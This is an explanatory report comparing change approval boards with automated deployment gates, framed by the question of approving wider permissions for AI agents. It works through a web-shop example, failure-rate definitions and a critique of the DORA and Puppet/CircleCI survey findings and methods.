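# Change Approval Boards and Automated Deployment Gates: What the Evidence Shows, and What It Implies for Widening an AI Agent's Permissions

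## What are change approval boards and automated deployment gates?

A change approval board (CAB) is a group of people outside a software team who review, authorise and schedule the team's changes before they can go into production, the live system that customers use. An automated deployment gate is a check, run by software, that lets a change proceed, stops it or reverses it according to a rule written beforehand. Boards belong to an older tradition of running computer systems carefully and centrally. Gates spread with continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in small steps, sometimes several times a day.

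Much of the argument between the two camps goes back to surveys by DORA, the DevOps Research and Assessment programme, now part of Google Cloud. The surveys linked approval from outside the team to slower delivery and found no evidence that it lowers the share of changes that fail. (In this report, DORA always means the research programme, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act appears under its full name.) The same choice now comes up with AI agents, which are systems that use tools to do things like edit files or deploy code. Does a named person have to approve letting an agent do more without asking, or can tests and monitoring do that job?

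### One price rule, two routes

An imaginary web shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more and wants to lower the threshold to £40. On a Wednesday morning, a developer changes a few lines of code and commits them (saves them to the team's shared code history).

On the first route, the developer opens a ticket. ServiceNow's *Change Management Process Guide* (2022), a template from a company that sells software for running IT departments, makes eighteen fields mandatory, including a justification, a test plan, a communication plan and a backout plan for undoing the change. The developer also rates the risk, based on factors such as how many users the change will affect and whether anyone has done something similar before. The service owner, here the person answerable for the checkout, then judges whether the ticket is good enough to go to the board, and sends it back with a comment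 if it isn't.

The board meets on Tuesdays, so the ticket waits six days. The members check the schedule for changes that might conflict and approve or reject each item. The ticket then moves to a stage called Scheduled, where, according to ServiceNow, nothing happens until the planned start date. Here that is the weekly release window on Thursday night, when an interruption would affect the fewest customers. The developer deploys the price rule alongside the other approved changes and closes the ticket as successful, successful with issues or unsuccessful. The few lines of code have taken eight and a half days to reach customers, and nobody was working on them for most of that time.

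On the second route, the developer asks a teammate to review the same lines. The teammate notices that the code gives free delivery above £40 but not at exactly £40, and approves the corrected version in the tool that stores the code. Software then runs the team's automated tests, which place pretend orders at £39.99, £40 and £40.01 and check the delivery charge on each. If the tests pass, the software gives the new version to 5% of visitors (a canary release) and compares their errors and completed orders with everyone else's. Under the team's rollback rule, all visitors automatically return to the old version if errors among the 5% exceed the old version's by more than an agreed margin. After half an hour without problems, the software gives everyone the new version, and the new threshold is live by lunchtime.

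Each route can miss a mistake that the other would catch. The board would probably never learn of the slip at exactly £40, because none of the eighteen fields holds the code. A threshold so low that the shop loses money on every parcel would pass the canary, because completed orders would go up. Someone from finance on the board might well have asked about that threshold.

### Where boards come from, and the kinds of change

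Change approval boards come from IT service management, the discipline of running an organisation's computer systems as services of an agreed quality. Its best-known guidance is ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, which grew from recommendations a British government agency wrote in the 1980s. The official ITIL glossary (2011) defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect IT services, including processes and documentation as well as code. By this definition, a new permission for an AI agent that works on a live service is also a change.

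The same glossary defines the change *advisory* board as a group that supports the assessment, prioritisation, authorisation and scheduling of changes, usually with members from IT, the business and outside suppliers. Karu (2023), who worked on a revision of ITIL's guidance, complains that organisations "sadly and wrongly" turned this into an approval board. The 2011 wording allows either reading, since a group that supports authorisation may or may not have a veto, but the board in the ServiceNow template does have one.

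How much of this process a change goes through depends on its type. A standard change is a low-risk, fairly common type that follows a set procedure and that the organisation has authorised in advance. ITIL's examples are resetting a password and providing a new employee's usual equipment. Under the ServiceNow scheme, a user can propose a template from an earlier change that did not fail. If the change management team decides that the type qualifies, later uses of the template skip the board. The delivery threshold change might qualify. *Continuous Delivery and ITIL* (2010), an essay on fitting frequent releases into the framework, cites an example from ITIL's own books of a routine, low-impact application change for seasonal variation, and recommends that organisations use standard changes much more than they do.

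IT Process Maps' *Change Management* defines a normal change as one that is neither standard nor an emergency. Normal changes, including the high-risk ones called major changes, go through the full sequence of assessment, authorisation and scheduling. Under ITIL, according to *Continuous Delivery and ITIL*, a change that affects several divisions needs the IT management board's approval, and the most expensive or riskiest changes go to the business's executives, which leaves the CAB with the low-risk ones. But the FCA, which regulates Britain's financial firms, reviewed a sample of firms' changes from 2019 and found that, in practice, the CAB was one of their key controls over major changes.

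Emergency changes have to go in as soon as possible, to end an outage or close a security hole. ITIL provides for a smaller emergency board, whose members the organisation may pick when it calls the meeting. ServiceNow requires approval only from the service owner and, if even that would take too long, lets staff write the ticket afterwards. Changes therefore get the least checking when the service is already in trouble. Emergencies made up 3–5% of all changes in the FCA's sample but almost 20% at some firms, and the FCA saw a link with ageing systems. DORA advises making the ordinary process quick and reliable enough for emergencies too.

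ITIL's current guidance does not require a board to approve normal changes, although people often blame ITIL for slow boards. ITIL 4, released in 2019, renamed change management "change enablement". AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* reproduces its stated purpose, which is to maximise the number of successful changes by assessing risks, authorising changes and managing the schedule. A designated "change authority", which need not be a board, approves normal changes. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide for its own staff, ITIL 4 encourages organisations to pass authorisation down to peer review or automated testing, with a CAB advising on high-impact changes. ITIL version 5 came out in 2026, but ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reported that the practice guides had not yet changed and that updates would follow in the second half of the year.

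### Segregation of duties

Organisations also keep boards because auditors want proof that somebody authorised each change. Segregation of duties is the rule that nobody may be the only approver of their own change. It guards against fraud, such as a developer diverting refunds to a private account, and against honest mistakes.

The rule requires a second person. As DORA states it, that person can be on the same team, and DORA recommends peer review as the way to meet the rule. In the web shop, the second person is the teammate who read the £40 rule, and the tool has recorded who approved which lines and when. That record is worth little unless the tool refuses any change that only its author has approved, and cancels an approval if the author edits the code afterwards. Nobody on the team should be able to switch these settings off alone. Automated tests can't replace the teammate here, since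 the author may have written the tests.

The board route is weaker on this point than it looks. In the ServiceNow template one role covers both requesting a change and carrying it out, so the developer who wrote the price rule may also be the one who deploys it. What the board approved was a description. Unless some other control ties the description to the code, only the developer knows whether they match. (A teammate, on the other hand, may be too friendly or too busy to object, and that is a fair point in favour of outsiders.)

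### Who decides, and on what information

Organisations often combine sign-off and gates. The ServiceNow template accepts tickets that a team's deployment tools open through a programming interface. In the process described in *Continuous Delivery and ITIL*, software tests every change. An authorised person then reads a report of what has changed since the last deployment and how the tests went, and deploys the change by pushing a button. Only the board members relevant to that type of change need to approve it, and they can do so electronically. According to the essay, approval can take seconds if everyone has agreed beforehand what information they need. The essay explicitly does not propose abolishing the board, and it suggests inviting board members to the team's planning meetings so that nothing on the list surprises them.

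DORA would also keep a CAB for coordinating between teams, improving the process, and making business decisions such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. It would no longer have the CAB review code in detail.

It is therefore more useful to ask who or what makes the decision, how far from the work, and on what information, than to ask whether there is a board. A board member who can see the altered lines and the test results can judge a change much better than one who reads "amend delivery threshold, low risk" as item 14 of 30, though an organisation chart would show the same board. DORA objects that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications, which is surely right about the £40 slip. But distance can also help. The developer may have no idea that the warehouse is replacing its label-printing software on the same night, while the board can spot this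 because it sees the whole schedule. The FCA suggested that many boards may work more like "flight control" than a check on quality.

### Four measures of delivery

DORA's measures have become the common way to compare change approval boards and automated deployment gates. The original four are lead time, deployment frequency, restore time and change failure rate.

Lead time is the time from when a developer commits a change to when it is running in production, so it doesn't include any approval that happens before the code is written. It is eight and a half days on the shop's first route and two or three hours on the second. If the shop's board approved the new threshold at a planning meeting, lead time would fall by days, even if the idea took just as long to reach customers.

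Deployment frequency is how often a team puts changes into production, and batch size is the amount of change in one release. A weekly release window limits a team to one deployment a week. Changes that accumulate between windows go out together, so a low deployment frequency usually comes with a large batch size.

Restore time is how long it takes to recover service after a failure. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, explains that before 2023 the measure included both failures caused by a change and failures with outside causes, such as a data centre outage. It now covers only failed deployments, so figures from before and after 2023 aren't directly comparable. DORA's 2019 finding on approvals predates its fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs, which it added in 2024.

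Change failure rate is the number of failed changes divided by the number deployed, where a failure is a degraded service that needs repair. Suppose the shop deploys 200 times in a quarter and 12 of those deployments need repair. The rate is 12 divided by 200, or 6%. The arithmetic is trivial, but the figure depends heavily on what the shop decides to count:

| What the shop counts | Sum | Rate |
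|---|---|---|
| Deployments that needed immediate repair | 12 / 200 | 6% |
| Those, plus 8 with small faults that could wait for a later fix | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Those 20, plus 10 that the canary rule rolled back | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Incidents per deployment, if the 12 failures caused 15 incidents | 15 / 200 | 7.5% |
| Releases with a failure, if the 200 changes go out in bundles of five | 12 / 40 | 30% |

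The 6% fits the current definition in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey), which counts a deployment as failed if it requires immediate intervention. The 2019 definition, as given in *State Of Dev Ops Report* (2019) on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, was broader. It covered problems that require remediation and did not mention urgency, so it would seem to include the eight small faults. Staff using the ServiceNow template might close those eight as "successful with issues", and someone would then have to decide whether that counts as a failure. The FCA's measures included incidents per change, so a single bad deployment can count several times.

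The ten canary rollbacks matter most for comparing gates with boards. CD Foundation (2025), an industry body for continuous delivery, defines the measure as the percentage of changes that end in a fault, an incident or a rollback. By that definition, all ten are failures, although in each case the gate did what the team built it to do and 95% of customers never saw the fault. The wide definition therefore counts faults that a gate catches this way but omits those that a board catches, because a rejected change is never deployed.

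The last row is skewed in the opposite direction. If no two of the twelve faulty changes share a release, the rate is five times as high as in the first row. The code and the faults are the same, and the rate rises only because the shop now divides by releases. Part of that difference is real, though, because when one change in a bundle of five fails and the shop rolls back the release, it also loses the other four.

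## What did the DORA surveys find about external approval?

DORA has consistently found that teams that need outside approval deliver more slowly, but its claims about failures have changed. In 2014 it claimed that outside approval hardly reduces failures, and by 2019 it was also arguing that outside approval leads to more of them. People often quote the two claims as one result, although the evidence that outside approval leads to more failures is much weaker.

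### 2014: boards against peer review

The finding first appeared in the *2014 State of DevOps Report* by Puppet Labs, IT Revolution Press and ThoughtWorks. More than 9,200 people answered the survey, according to Microsoft's blog post *Happy Happier DevOps*. About 30% worked for technology companies, about 30% worked in IT operations, and only 2.3% were top executives. For most questions, respondents rated statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Earlier surveys had mostly asked yes-or-no questions.

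The researchers compared approval by an outside body, such as a CAB, with code review by colleagues. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), written by one of the researchers, reports that outside approval significantly affected throughput (lead time and deployment frequency) "while doing almost nothing to improve stability" (restore time and change failure rate). Microsoft also lists peer-reviewed approval among five predictors of high IT performance, meaning practices that tend to go with high scores, whether or not they cause them.

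So the 2014 claim about stability is that an expected benefit was missing. Nothing in it implies that boards make changes fail.

### 2018: "worse than having no change approval process"

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) gives the fullest account of the findings on external approval. The book draws on four annual surveys, from 2014 to 2017, with over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. The approval results may rest on fewer responses, because DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) cites only the 2014 report when it refers to the earlier research on approval. The 2014 and 2018 statements may therefore largely report the same result.

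The book compares four arrangements: an outside body approves every production change, only high-risk changes need approval, the team relies on peer review, or there is no approval process. Teams with peer review or no approval process had higher delivery performance than teams that needed outside approval for every change. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

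When Forsgren and colleagues looked at each measure separately, they found that external approval was associated with worse lead time, deployment frequency and restore time, and had no correlation with change failure rate. (They write that approval was "negatively correlated" with lead time, which would literally mean shorter lead times, but they clearly mean worse performance.) Restore times may be longer because a repair is itself a change and has to wait for the same approvers.

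From this, Forsgren and colleagues concluded that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". "Worse" refers to software delivery performance, which they define by all four measures, including change failure rate, and they used all four to sort teams into high, medium and low performers. Since external approval had no correlation with change failure rate, the worse performance must come from the other three measures. Teams with external approval released later and less often and took longer to recover.

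The four measures also don't cover everything a board is for. The refund fraud that segregation of duties guards against would not affect any of them, because the service would keep running. Neither would a change that works perfectly but was a bad business decision.

Two other remarks in the book are hard to reconcile. Forsgren and colleagues list whether an organisation has a CAB among the factors that did not predict performance, but later write that boards are negatively correlated with both tempo and stability. Perhaps this is because some boards only coordinate, so having a board is different from needing its approval. Stability includes restore time, so the worse restore times would be enough to justify the claim about stability, even with no difference in failures.

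### 2019: heavyweight and clear processes

Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey, for which DORA built two new scores. One measured whether a respondent's organisation had a heavyweight process, in which significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a CAB or a senior manager. The other measured whether it had a clear process, in which team members were confident of getting changes approved in good time and knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted" for the kinds of change they usually made.

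Respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. Clear processes were also associated with less burnout.

Low performers were 12% of the sample. If half of all respondents had a heavyweight process, these multiples imply that about 17% of those respondents were low performers, against about 7% of the rest. Whatever share of respondents had a heavyweight process, at least two thirds of them were not low performers. Elite performers were 20% of the sample, so if half of respondents had a clear process, about 26% of those respondents were elite, against 14% of the others.

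Members of the low group also reported that 46–60% of their changes failed, while the median for every other group was in the 0–15% band. DORA sorted respondents on all four measures at once, so this gap and the 2.6 figure don't show that heavyweight approval multiplies failures. Low performers also deployed between once a month and once every six months and took one to six months to get a change live, so slow approval pushes a team towards that group even if its changes rarely fail. DORA tested separately whether more formal approval went with lower failure rates and found no evidence that it did.

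On the same page, DORA says its previous research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Literally, that means heavyweight approval came with fewer failures, which is the benefit that boards are supposed to bring. But DORA is almost certainly using "negatively" loosely, as the book does, and the 2014 report it cites for this claim found next to no effect on stability.

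The 1.8 figure is for having a clear change process, not for using peer review. A board with a published timetable and predictable decisions could count as a clear process, so an organisation could score high on both clear process and heavyweight approval. DORA gives no result for organisations that did. The 2019 definition of heavyweight approval also covers "significant changes", so the harm found that year is a little surprising, because the book found that approval limited to high-risk changes made no difference. The two questions differ, though, because approval of a high-risk change can come from inside the team.

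### From delay to larger batches to more failures

DORA proposed that outside approval raises the failure rate because more approvals slow the process, a slow process leads to larger and less frequent releases, larger releases have a higher impact on the live system, and the extra risk leads to more failed changes. It tested this as a single hypothesis and reported that the data supported it, with no separate figure for any step. The amount of evidence varies widely from step to step.

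*More approvals slow the process.* All the surveys support this, as expected, since waiting for a weekly meeting adds time. The surveys don't show how much of a slow team's delay comes from approval and how much comes from other things that slow organisations have in common.

*A slow process leads to larger releases.* Here the evidence is indirect. Forsgren and colleagues found batch size hard to measure across organisations, so they used deployment frequency as a stand-in. That works only if the team produces the same amount of work either way. A team that loses a day a week to tickets and meetings might deploy half as often and also write less, and its releases would then be less than twice as large. (The FCA has since looked at release size in firms' own records.)

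DORA published no direct measure of whether larger releases have a higher impact on the live system. The closest measure is restore time, since a fault is harder to find among fifty changes than among two, but restore time also depends on how quickly the repair gets approved.

The performance groups offer some support for the claim that the extra risk leads to more failures, because in 2019 the low performers deployed least often and had the highest failure rate. The pattern is faint above the low group. Elite performers deployed several times a day and medium performers between once a week and once a month, yet both had a median failure rate in the 0–15% band, though the elite average was lower. Forsgren and colleagues report that in 2016 medium performers had a failure rate of 31–45%, higher than the 16–30% of low performers, who deployed less often. They had no firm explanation, but guessed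 that medium performers were in the middle of rebuilding old systems and neglecting repairs. Some of the rise in failure rate with batch size may also come from how failures are counted, as with the web shop's bundles of five.

If all these steps held and nothing worked in the opposite direction, teams with outside approval should have had a higher failure rate, but Forsgren and colleagues found no correlation. The later steps may be weak, or boards may stop some bad changes while the harm from delay cancels the benefit. Suppose 12 of the web shop's 200 changes would fail without a board. If the board rejected three of the 12, but the larger releases it caused made three others fail, the rate would still be about 6%, and a survey of many such shops would find no correlation. If so, an organisation that kept the checking and removed the delay would have a lower failure rate than one with a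 board or one without.

The surveys don't show which of these explanations is right. DORA warns that organisations that respond to a bad release by adding approvals will probably "make things worse". The surveys support this warning fairly well for speed. For failures, the warning holds only if approvals cause more of them, which the surveys don't establish. Because the surveys found no correlation between approvals and failures, they do support the more modest advice not to count on extra approvals to reduce failures.

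### What DORA recommends

DORA recommends replacing external approval with peer review during development. A teammate approves every change, either by writing the code with its author (pair programming) or by reviewing it before it joins the main version. Automated tests and monitoring then look for bad changes before and after release. Software can also enforce limits that a reviewer can't waive. DORA's example is a check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold.

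The evidence for this package is uneven. The comparison between peer review and outside approval comes from the earlier surveys, since neither of the new scores in 2019 isolated peer review. The surveys report separate results for automated testing. A team that adopts the package changes several things at once, so if it then has fewer failures, peer review may not be the reason. Changes can also end up waiting for peer review. Lead times among the best performers rose from under an hour in 2018 to between an hour and a day in 2019, and DORA suggested that heavier code review and approval processes might be the cause.

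In its current guidance, DORA lists treating every change the same way as a common mistake, because it uses up the attention that risky changes need. DORA advises organisations to detect high-risk changes early and give them additional scrutiny. It does not specify who should review them, so a team could follow the advice and still have someone outside the team review its most dangerous changes.

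The board would still coordinate and advise, but it would no longer approve individual changes. DORA considers such approval impossible in practice once teams release continuously. The board's help for teams would include guidance and money for things like test automation. An organisation that isn't ready for this can start by explaining its existing process better, which is the practice the 1.8 figure relates to.

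DORA suggests tracking progress by measuring what proportion of changes need manual approval, broken down by risk, and how long changes wait for outside approvers. As approval moves into the team, it also advises measuring how long changes wait for colleagues to approve them.

### A second survey, by Puppet and CircleCI

Puppet published the 2014 to 2017 surveys with Forsgren, Humble and Kim, then continued the series without them. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* draws on over 2,400 respondents and has a chapter on change management. Both companies sell software that automates delivery, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but the survey is a useful check because a different team wrote the questions.

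They asked about two styles of approval. *Orthodox* approval means that a committee such as a CAB approves changes, several levels of management have to agree, changes go in only during set windows, and the person who requests a change can't carry it out. *Adaptive* approval means that the team approves its own changes, reviews them afterwards to find improvements, and can get approval in advance by showing that a change is safe. They also asked about automation, including canary releases, and sorted respondents into four groups:

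| Group | Orthodox approval | Automation | Implementation success | Efficiency | Respondents' opinion of their process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationally mature | High | High | Low | Lowest | Highest |
| Governance-focused | High | Low | Very low | Low | Low |
| Engineering-driven | Low | High | Highest | Highest | Less favourable |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | Good | High | Not positive |

The "operationally mature" and "engineering-driven" groups are the most useful to compare, because both automate heavily and their approval processes differ mainly in the use of orthodox approval. The operationally mature group, which had the board, did worse. Even the ad hoc companies, with little process or automation, did better than both groups that relied on orthodox approval, which fits the claim in *Accelerate* that having no approval process is better than external approval. But the groups differ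 in other ways too. In the operationally mature group, 78% of respondents worked at companies with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion, compared with 24% in the engineering-driven group, and 37% worked in information security, compared with 5%.

Puppet and CircleCI found high inefficiency at 9% of firms with little orthodox approval, 58% of firms with a medium amount and 83% of firms with a lot, and so describe the last group as nine times more likely to be inefficient. Much of this difference follows from the definitions. A firm counted as efficient if, among other things, a change needed only one approval and the mandatory wait was under two weeks. A firm counted as orthodox if, among other things, several levels of management had to approve changes and changes had to wait for set windows. A process with many approvals will always score badly on a scale that deducts points for approvals,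 so the 83% figure does not show whether the extra approvals have any benefit.

The survey asked about change failure rate, but Puppet and CircleCI combined the answers with deployment frequency into the single score for implementation success. A company could get a low score by deploying rarely, even if its changes failed no more often than anyone else's. The researchers do remark that operationally mature companies had a lower rate of successful changes, which would suggest more failures under orthodox approval. But they give no failure rate for any of the four groups, so readers can't judge the size of the gap.

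The survey also describes how boards behave, which DORA's figures leave out. Respondents at operationally mature companies reported that approvers often approved changes without proper consideration, and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. These same respondents rated their process the highest, including on whether it reduced risk. If many boards in the DORA surveys worked like this, the lack of an effect on failures might reflect careless approval more than careful approval by outsiders.

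Among companies that had gone furthest in adopting modern delivery practices, only 8% of the operationally mature ones could deploy on demand, compared with 45% of the engineering-driven ones. But 75% of the operationally mature companies could fix a critical security hole within a day, compared with 60% of the engineering-driven ones. The operationally mature companies may have had a fast route for urgent security fixes, or may have cared more about them.

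## Can surveys show that approval boards do not work?

Surveys can show that people who work under approval boards report slower delivery, which is good evidence that boards cause some of the delay. Surveys are much weaker evidence on whether boards prevent failures. DORA's main result on failures is that it found no correlation, but a survey could easily find none even if a board prevented a quarter of the failures on a risky system.

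### From a questionnaire to a finding

Forsgren and colleagues recruited respondents for the surveys behind *Accelerate* by emailing their mailing lists and posting invitations on Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook. They wanted people who worked in technology, especially those who knew about DevOps, the movement to bring software development and operations together. They also asked recipients to invite friends and colleagues, a method called snowball or referral sampling.

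Many of the questions are statements that respondents rate on a seven-point scale of agreement. DORA's *Survey Questions*, which lists the wording behind its main model, has only two statements on change approval, one about a senior manager and one about an external body.

A single question is a poor measure of something as broad as a process, because people read the same words differently. Researchers therefore ask several questions about the same thing and combine the answers into one score, called a construct. Derek DeBellis, DORA's lead researcher, described the current procedure to DX, a newsletter on developer productivity. The team writes about 700 candidate questions with the help of experts, then tests them for length and clarity. After the survey closes, they remove people who seem not to have answered in good faith. They then run an exploratory factor analysis to find questions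 whose answers rise and fall together, without specifying the groups in advance. Finally, they run a confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the resulting groups fit the data.

A construct is reliable if its questions get consistent answers, and valid if it measures what it is named for. Part of testing validity is checking, for example, that answers to the two statements on approval agree more closely with each other than with answers about burnout. These tests can show that the answers are consistent, but not that they are true. If everyone at a firm wrongly believes that the board must approve every change, their answers will still be consistent.

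DORA has said that change failure rate has long been "an outlier" among its four delivery measures, a remark quoted by Stephens (2024) in *DORA Report 2024*. Stephens works for RedMonk, an analyst firm that has Google as a client. In 2024 DORA found that failure rate correlated closely with the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs, and it began to count restore time as a measure of speed instead of stability. *Accelerate* linked external approval to worse results on three measures, and under the new grouping all three are measures of speed.

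To relate the constructs to outcomes, Forsgren and colleagues used two forms of regression, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others in the model constant. DeBellis told the podcast Engineering Enablement that DORA now relies mostly on structural equation models, which are sets of equations that describe how the questions relate to the constructs and how the constructs relate to each other. In 2022 he fitted one large model, but in 2023 he switched to several small ones because adding variables to the large one had made the relationships harder to interpret.

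DORA produces its performance tiers separately, using cluster analysis to group respondents who gave similar answers on the four delivery measures. The analysis does not take approval into account. Forsgren and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of groups within groups, because they had no theory about how many groups to expect. The method groups respondents only by similarity, so the researchers have to decide afterwards which group to call "high" and which "low".

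### Why ask people at all?

Forsgren and Kersten argue in *DevOps Metrics* that an organisation needs survey data as well as the data that its ticketing and deployment systems record automatically, because a system can only report what passes through it. A code repository, for example, can't show how much work people never put into it. Similarly, a system would not record an approval that a manager gave in a corridor, or a team's decision to skip the board.

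Forsgren and Kersten also point out that linking a large organisation's tools often takes several years, while a survey takes weeks. DORA wanted to compare thousands of organisations, each with different tools, so it could hardly have relied on system data. Surveys can also reveal gaps in that data. If engineers report long waits while the system shows short ones, the system may be measuring only part of the process. Forsgren and Kersten argue that surveys are harder to falsify too, because one person with full access can corrupt a system's figures, while skewing a survey takes many people.

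This is a good case for using surveys, but it comes with a limit that Forsgren and Kersten state themselves. They say that surveys can capture "broad strokes" and that nobody should rely on them for detailed information. Their example is deployment frequency, where people can generally say whether they deploy on demand, weekly, monthly or yearly. They don't make the same claim for failure rates. (Both had a business interest in the subject, since Forsgren ran DORA, then a separate company, and Kersten ran the software firm Tasktop.)

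### Who answers, and what they know

The sample is the most obvious weakness. In *My Foreword to Accelerate*, Fowler (2018) warmly recommends the book but wonders how well its respondents represent the wider IT world, and says he would be more confident if other teams confirmed the results by other methods. He also worries that he likes the conclusions because they match his own advice. His employer, ThoughtWorks, co-published the 2014 report. Recruitment could easily skew the results on boards in particular, because the chair of a well-run board at an insurer is probably not on a DevOps mailing list, while a DevOps enthusiast who has to submit tickets to a board probably has strong views about it.

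Nobody has a list of everyone who delivers software, so DORA couldn't have drawn a random sample. An unrepresentative sample can still show a relationship accurately, since a weekly meeting delays an enthusiast's changes as much as anyone else's. But it can mislead if the decision to answer depends on both the board and the results. If people with boards mostly answer when delivery is going badly, the survey will miss the boards that work.

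Another objection is that the same person reports both the practice and its results. Junade Ali, writing on HackerNoon, imagines asking people whether their colleagues eat lots of greens and whether those colleagues work out a lot. People who like their workplace might say yes to both, so the answers would correlate even if greens had no effect on exercise. Likewise, a developer who is fed up with her employer might strongly agree that everything needs approval and also give a pessimistic figure for failures.

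Forsgren and colleagues tried to limit this bias by asking about concrete practices. Warne's *Book review* gives the example of asking how often a team runs integration tests instead of whether it practises "continuous integration", so that no answer looks like the right one. Whether a board must approve changes is also a fairly concrete question. The results partly defend DORA too, because if discontent had strongly affected the answers, teams that needed external approval should have reported higher failure rates, and *Accelerate* found no such link. Either the bias is small, or it is large enough to cancel out a real benefit from boards, which would weaken the case for abolishing them.

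Ali has his own interests here. He polled engineers with the research firm Survation. DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* reports that Survation collected similar data for Engprax, a software auditing firm, and that this data was also used to criticize DORA's methods. Ali's evidence also comes from surveys. In one, 98% of British business decision-makers agreed that software teams should aim to deliver high-quality software on time, which few people would deny.

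The objection about failure rates is more damaging. Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, has asked hundreds of people for data and found that most don't have any, so he suspects that DORA's respondents were guessing, though he admits he has no DevOps experience. A reader who commented on Warne's review described an employer that introduced a "first time right" target, after which managers approved every change in a way that meant it couldn't fail. The official failure rate was 0%, and an employee could honestly have reported that figure in a survey.

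Even a respondent who knows the exact failure rate may not be able to report it. The book gives failure rates only in bands, so if a board cut the web shop's rate from 12% to 6%, the shop would stay in the lowest band even though its rate had halved. DeBellis calls ranges like these "tricky". As a safeguard, he clusters the data in four different ways and is more confident if three of them give similar answers. This shows whether the tiers depend on the clustering method, but if respondents guessed badly, all four ways use the same bad guesses. DORA's current question asks for a percentage between 0 and 100 instead of a band, but it still relies on respondents' guesses.

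The wording of the questions may also blur the results. The statements on approval are about the respondent's *organisation*, but the failure question is about the main application the respondent works on. If a bank's board approves most changes but exempts the mobile app, a developer on the app could truthfully agree that the organisation requires approval and then report failure rates for changes the board never reviewed.

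### What "predicts" means

Forsgren and colleagues say the arrows in their diagrams can be read as "drives", "predicts", "affects" or "impacts". But their data come from cross-sectional surveys, which question people once and don't follow the same teams over time. They acknowledge this, and say they lacked the data for causal analysis, which usually needs randomised experiments. In ordinary English, however, "drives" means "causes", and readers have taken it that way. Dan North, a consultant whose praise is printed at the front of the book, credits it with proving "not just correlation but a causal link". Warne read the chapters on method with interest but still had to ask his readers whether the book had established causation. Keunwoo Lee, a software engineer, writes in *A review of Accelerate* that the book's statistical language is sloppy enough to make him doubt the method behind it,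 although he thinks most of its advice is fine.

The researchers defend the word "predicts" by saying that they began with a theory, derived a hypothesis from it and tested whether the data agreed, rather than searching for correlations and explaining them afterwards. They also point out that companies won't sacrifice profits to serve as a control group.

Jones traces the theory to a 2015 paper by Forsgren and Humble and to the economic order quantity, a formula from stock control. Larger orders cost a shop more to store, but smaller ones mean paying the fixed cost of ordering more often. The cheapest order size is Q = √(2DK/h), where D is yearly demand, K is the fixed cost per order and h is the yearly cost of storing one item. In software, K is the cost of making a release and h is the value lost while finished work waits. If a board's paperwork makes each release four times as expensive,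 the best release size doubles. So there was a reason to expect boards to lead to larger releases before anyone looked at the survey answers. Jones objects that DORA measured neither cost.

A theory also doesn't rule out reverse causation. DORA warns against adding approvals after a bad release, which implies that some organisations do this. In those organisations, failures lead to boards, so a survey taken afterwards would find boards where failures are common, and the boards would look worse than they are.

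DORA's wording has become more careful. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), as quoted by RedMonk, compares "two people who share the same traits, environment, and processes" and estimates what each "will report". That report is about AI use, but the same wording would fairly describe what a survey can estimate about boards. The estimate would still depend on whether DORA had asked about all the traits that matter.

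### What outsiders can check

Ali's first complaint is that DORA doesn't publish its raw data. He compares DORA with members of the British Polling Council, who must release full tables and the questions asked within two working days of publishing a poll. Jones, writing about the 2015 survey, says he has not seen the questions.

DORA has since answered part of this by publishing its questions, and its 2025 report has a chapter on method. It may have good reason to withhold individual answers, which could identify an employer. But a table of failure rates with and without external approval, with the number of respondents in each group, would identify nobody. Without that table, outsiders can't tell whether DORA found no correlation because boards make almost no difference or because the answers were too scattered to reveal a difference.

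The performance tiers are also hard to use as a yardstick, because DORA derives new ones from each year's answers. Jones asks why there were three tiers rather than four or five, and notes that the 2015 paper says only that three "emerged". Stephens points out that there was no elite tier in 2022, and that in 2024 the medium tier had a lower failure rate than the high tier. The typical low performer deployed between once a month and once every six months in 2016, but between once a week and once a month in 2017. A team that deployed every three weeks in both years could therefore have come to resemble the low tier without changing anything.

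In DORA's favour, tiers derived from the data are less arbitrary than ones a consultant made up, and nobody claims they are fixed standards. Among the findings on boards, the 2019 link between heavyweight approval and low performance depends on where that year's clustering set the boundaries between tiers, but the separate results for each delivery measure don't depend on the tiers.

Google Cloud also has a commercial interest in the answer, as Puppet did before it, and so do some of the sponsors. Forsgren, Humble and Kim founded DORA as a company and sold it to Google in 2018. Ali and Jones both remark that findings in favour of frequent deployment suit Google's business. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) lists two grades of sponsor on its cover, and the sponsors of the 2025 research include Octopus Deploy and Opsera, which both sell software for automating releases.

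DORA has published results that go against the commercial interest of its owner, Google, which sells AI tools to developers. According to Stephens, DORA estimated in 2024 that a 25% rise in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. Google's interest in the findings doesn't make them wrong, and if sponsorship has an influence, it probably affects which questions get asked. DORA's published questions on approval cover who has to approve, but not how many bad changes the approvers stopped, which a defender of boards would want to know.

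### "No correlation" and "no effect"

Suppose a survey covers 100 payment systems, all with boards, and 100 company websites, none with boards. Payment systems are complicated, and 20% of changes to them would fail without a board. The boards catch some of the bad changes and lower the failure rate to 15%. Websites are simpler, and 15% of changes to them fail without a board.

| | With a board | Without a board |
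|---|---|---|
| Payment systems | 15% (in the survey) | 20% (nobody sees this) |
| Company websites | No such cases | 15% (in the survey) |

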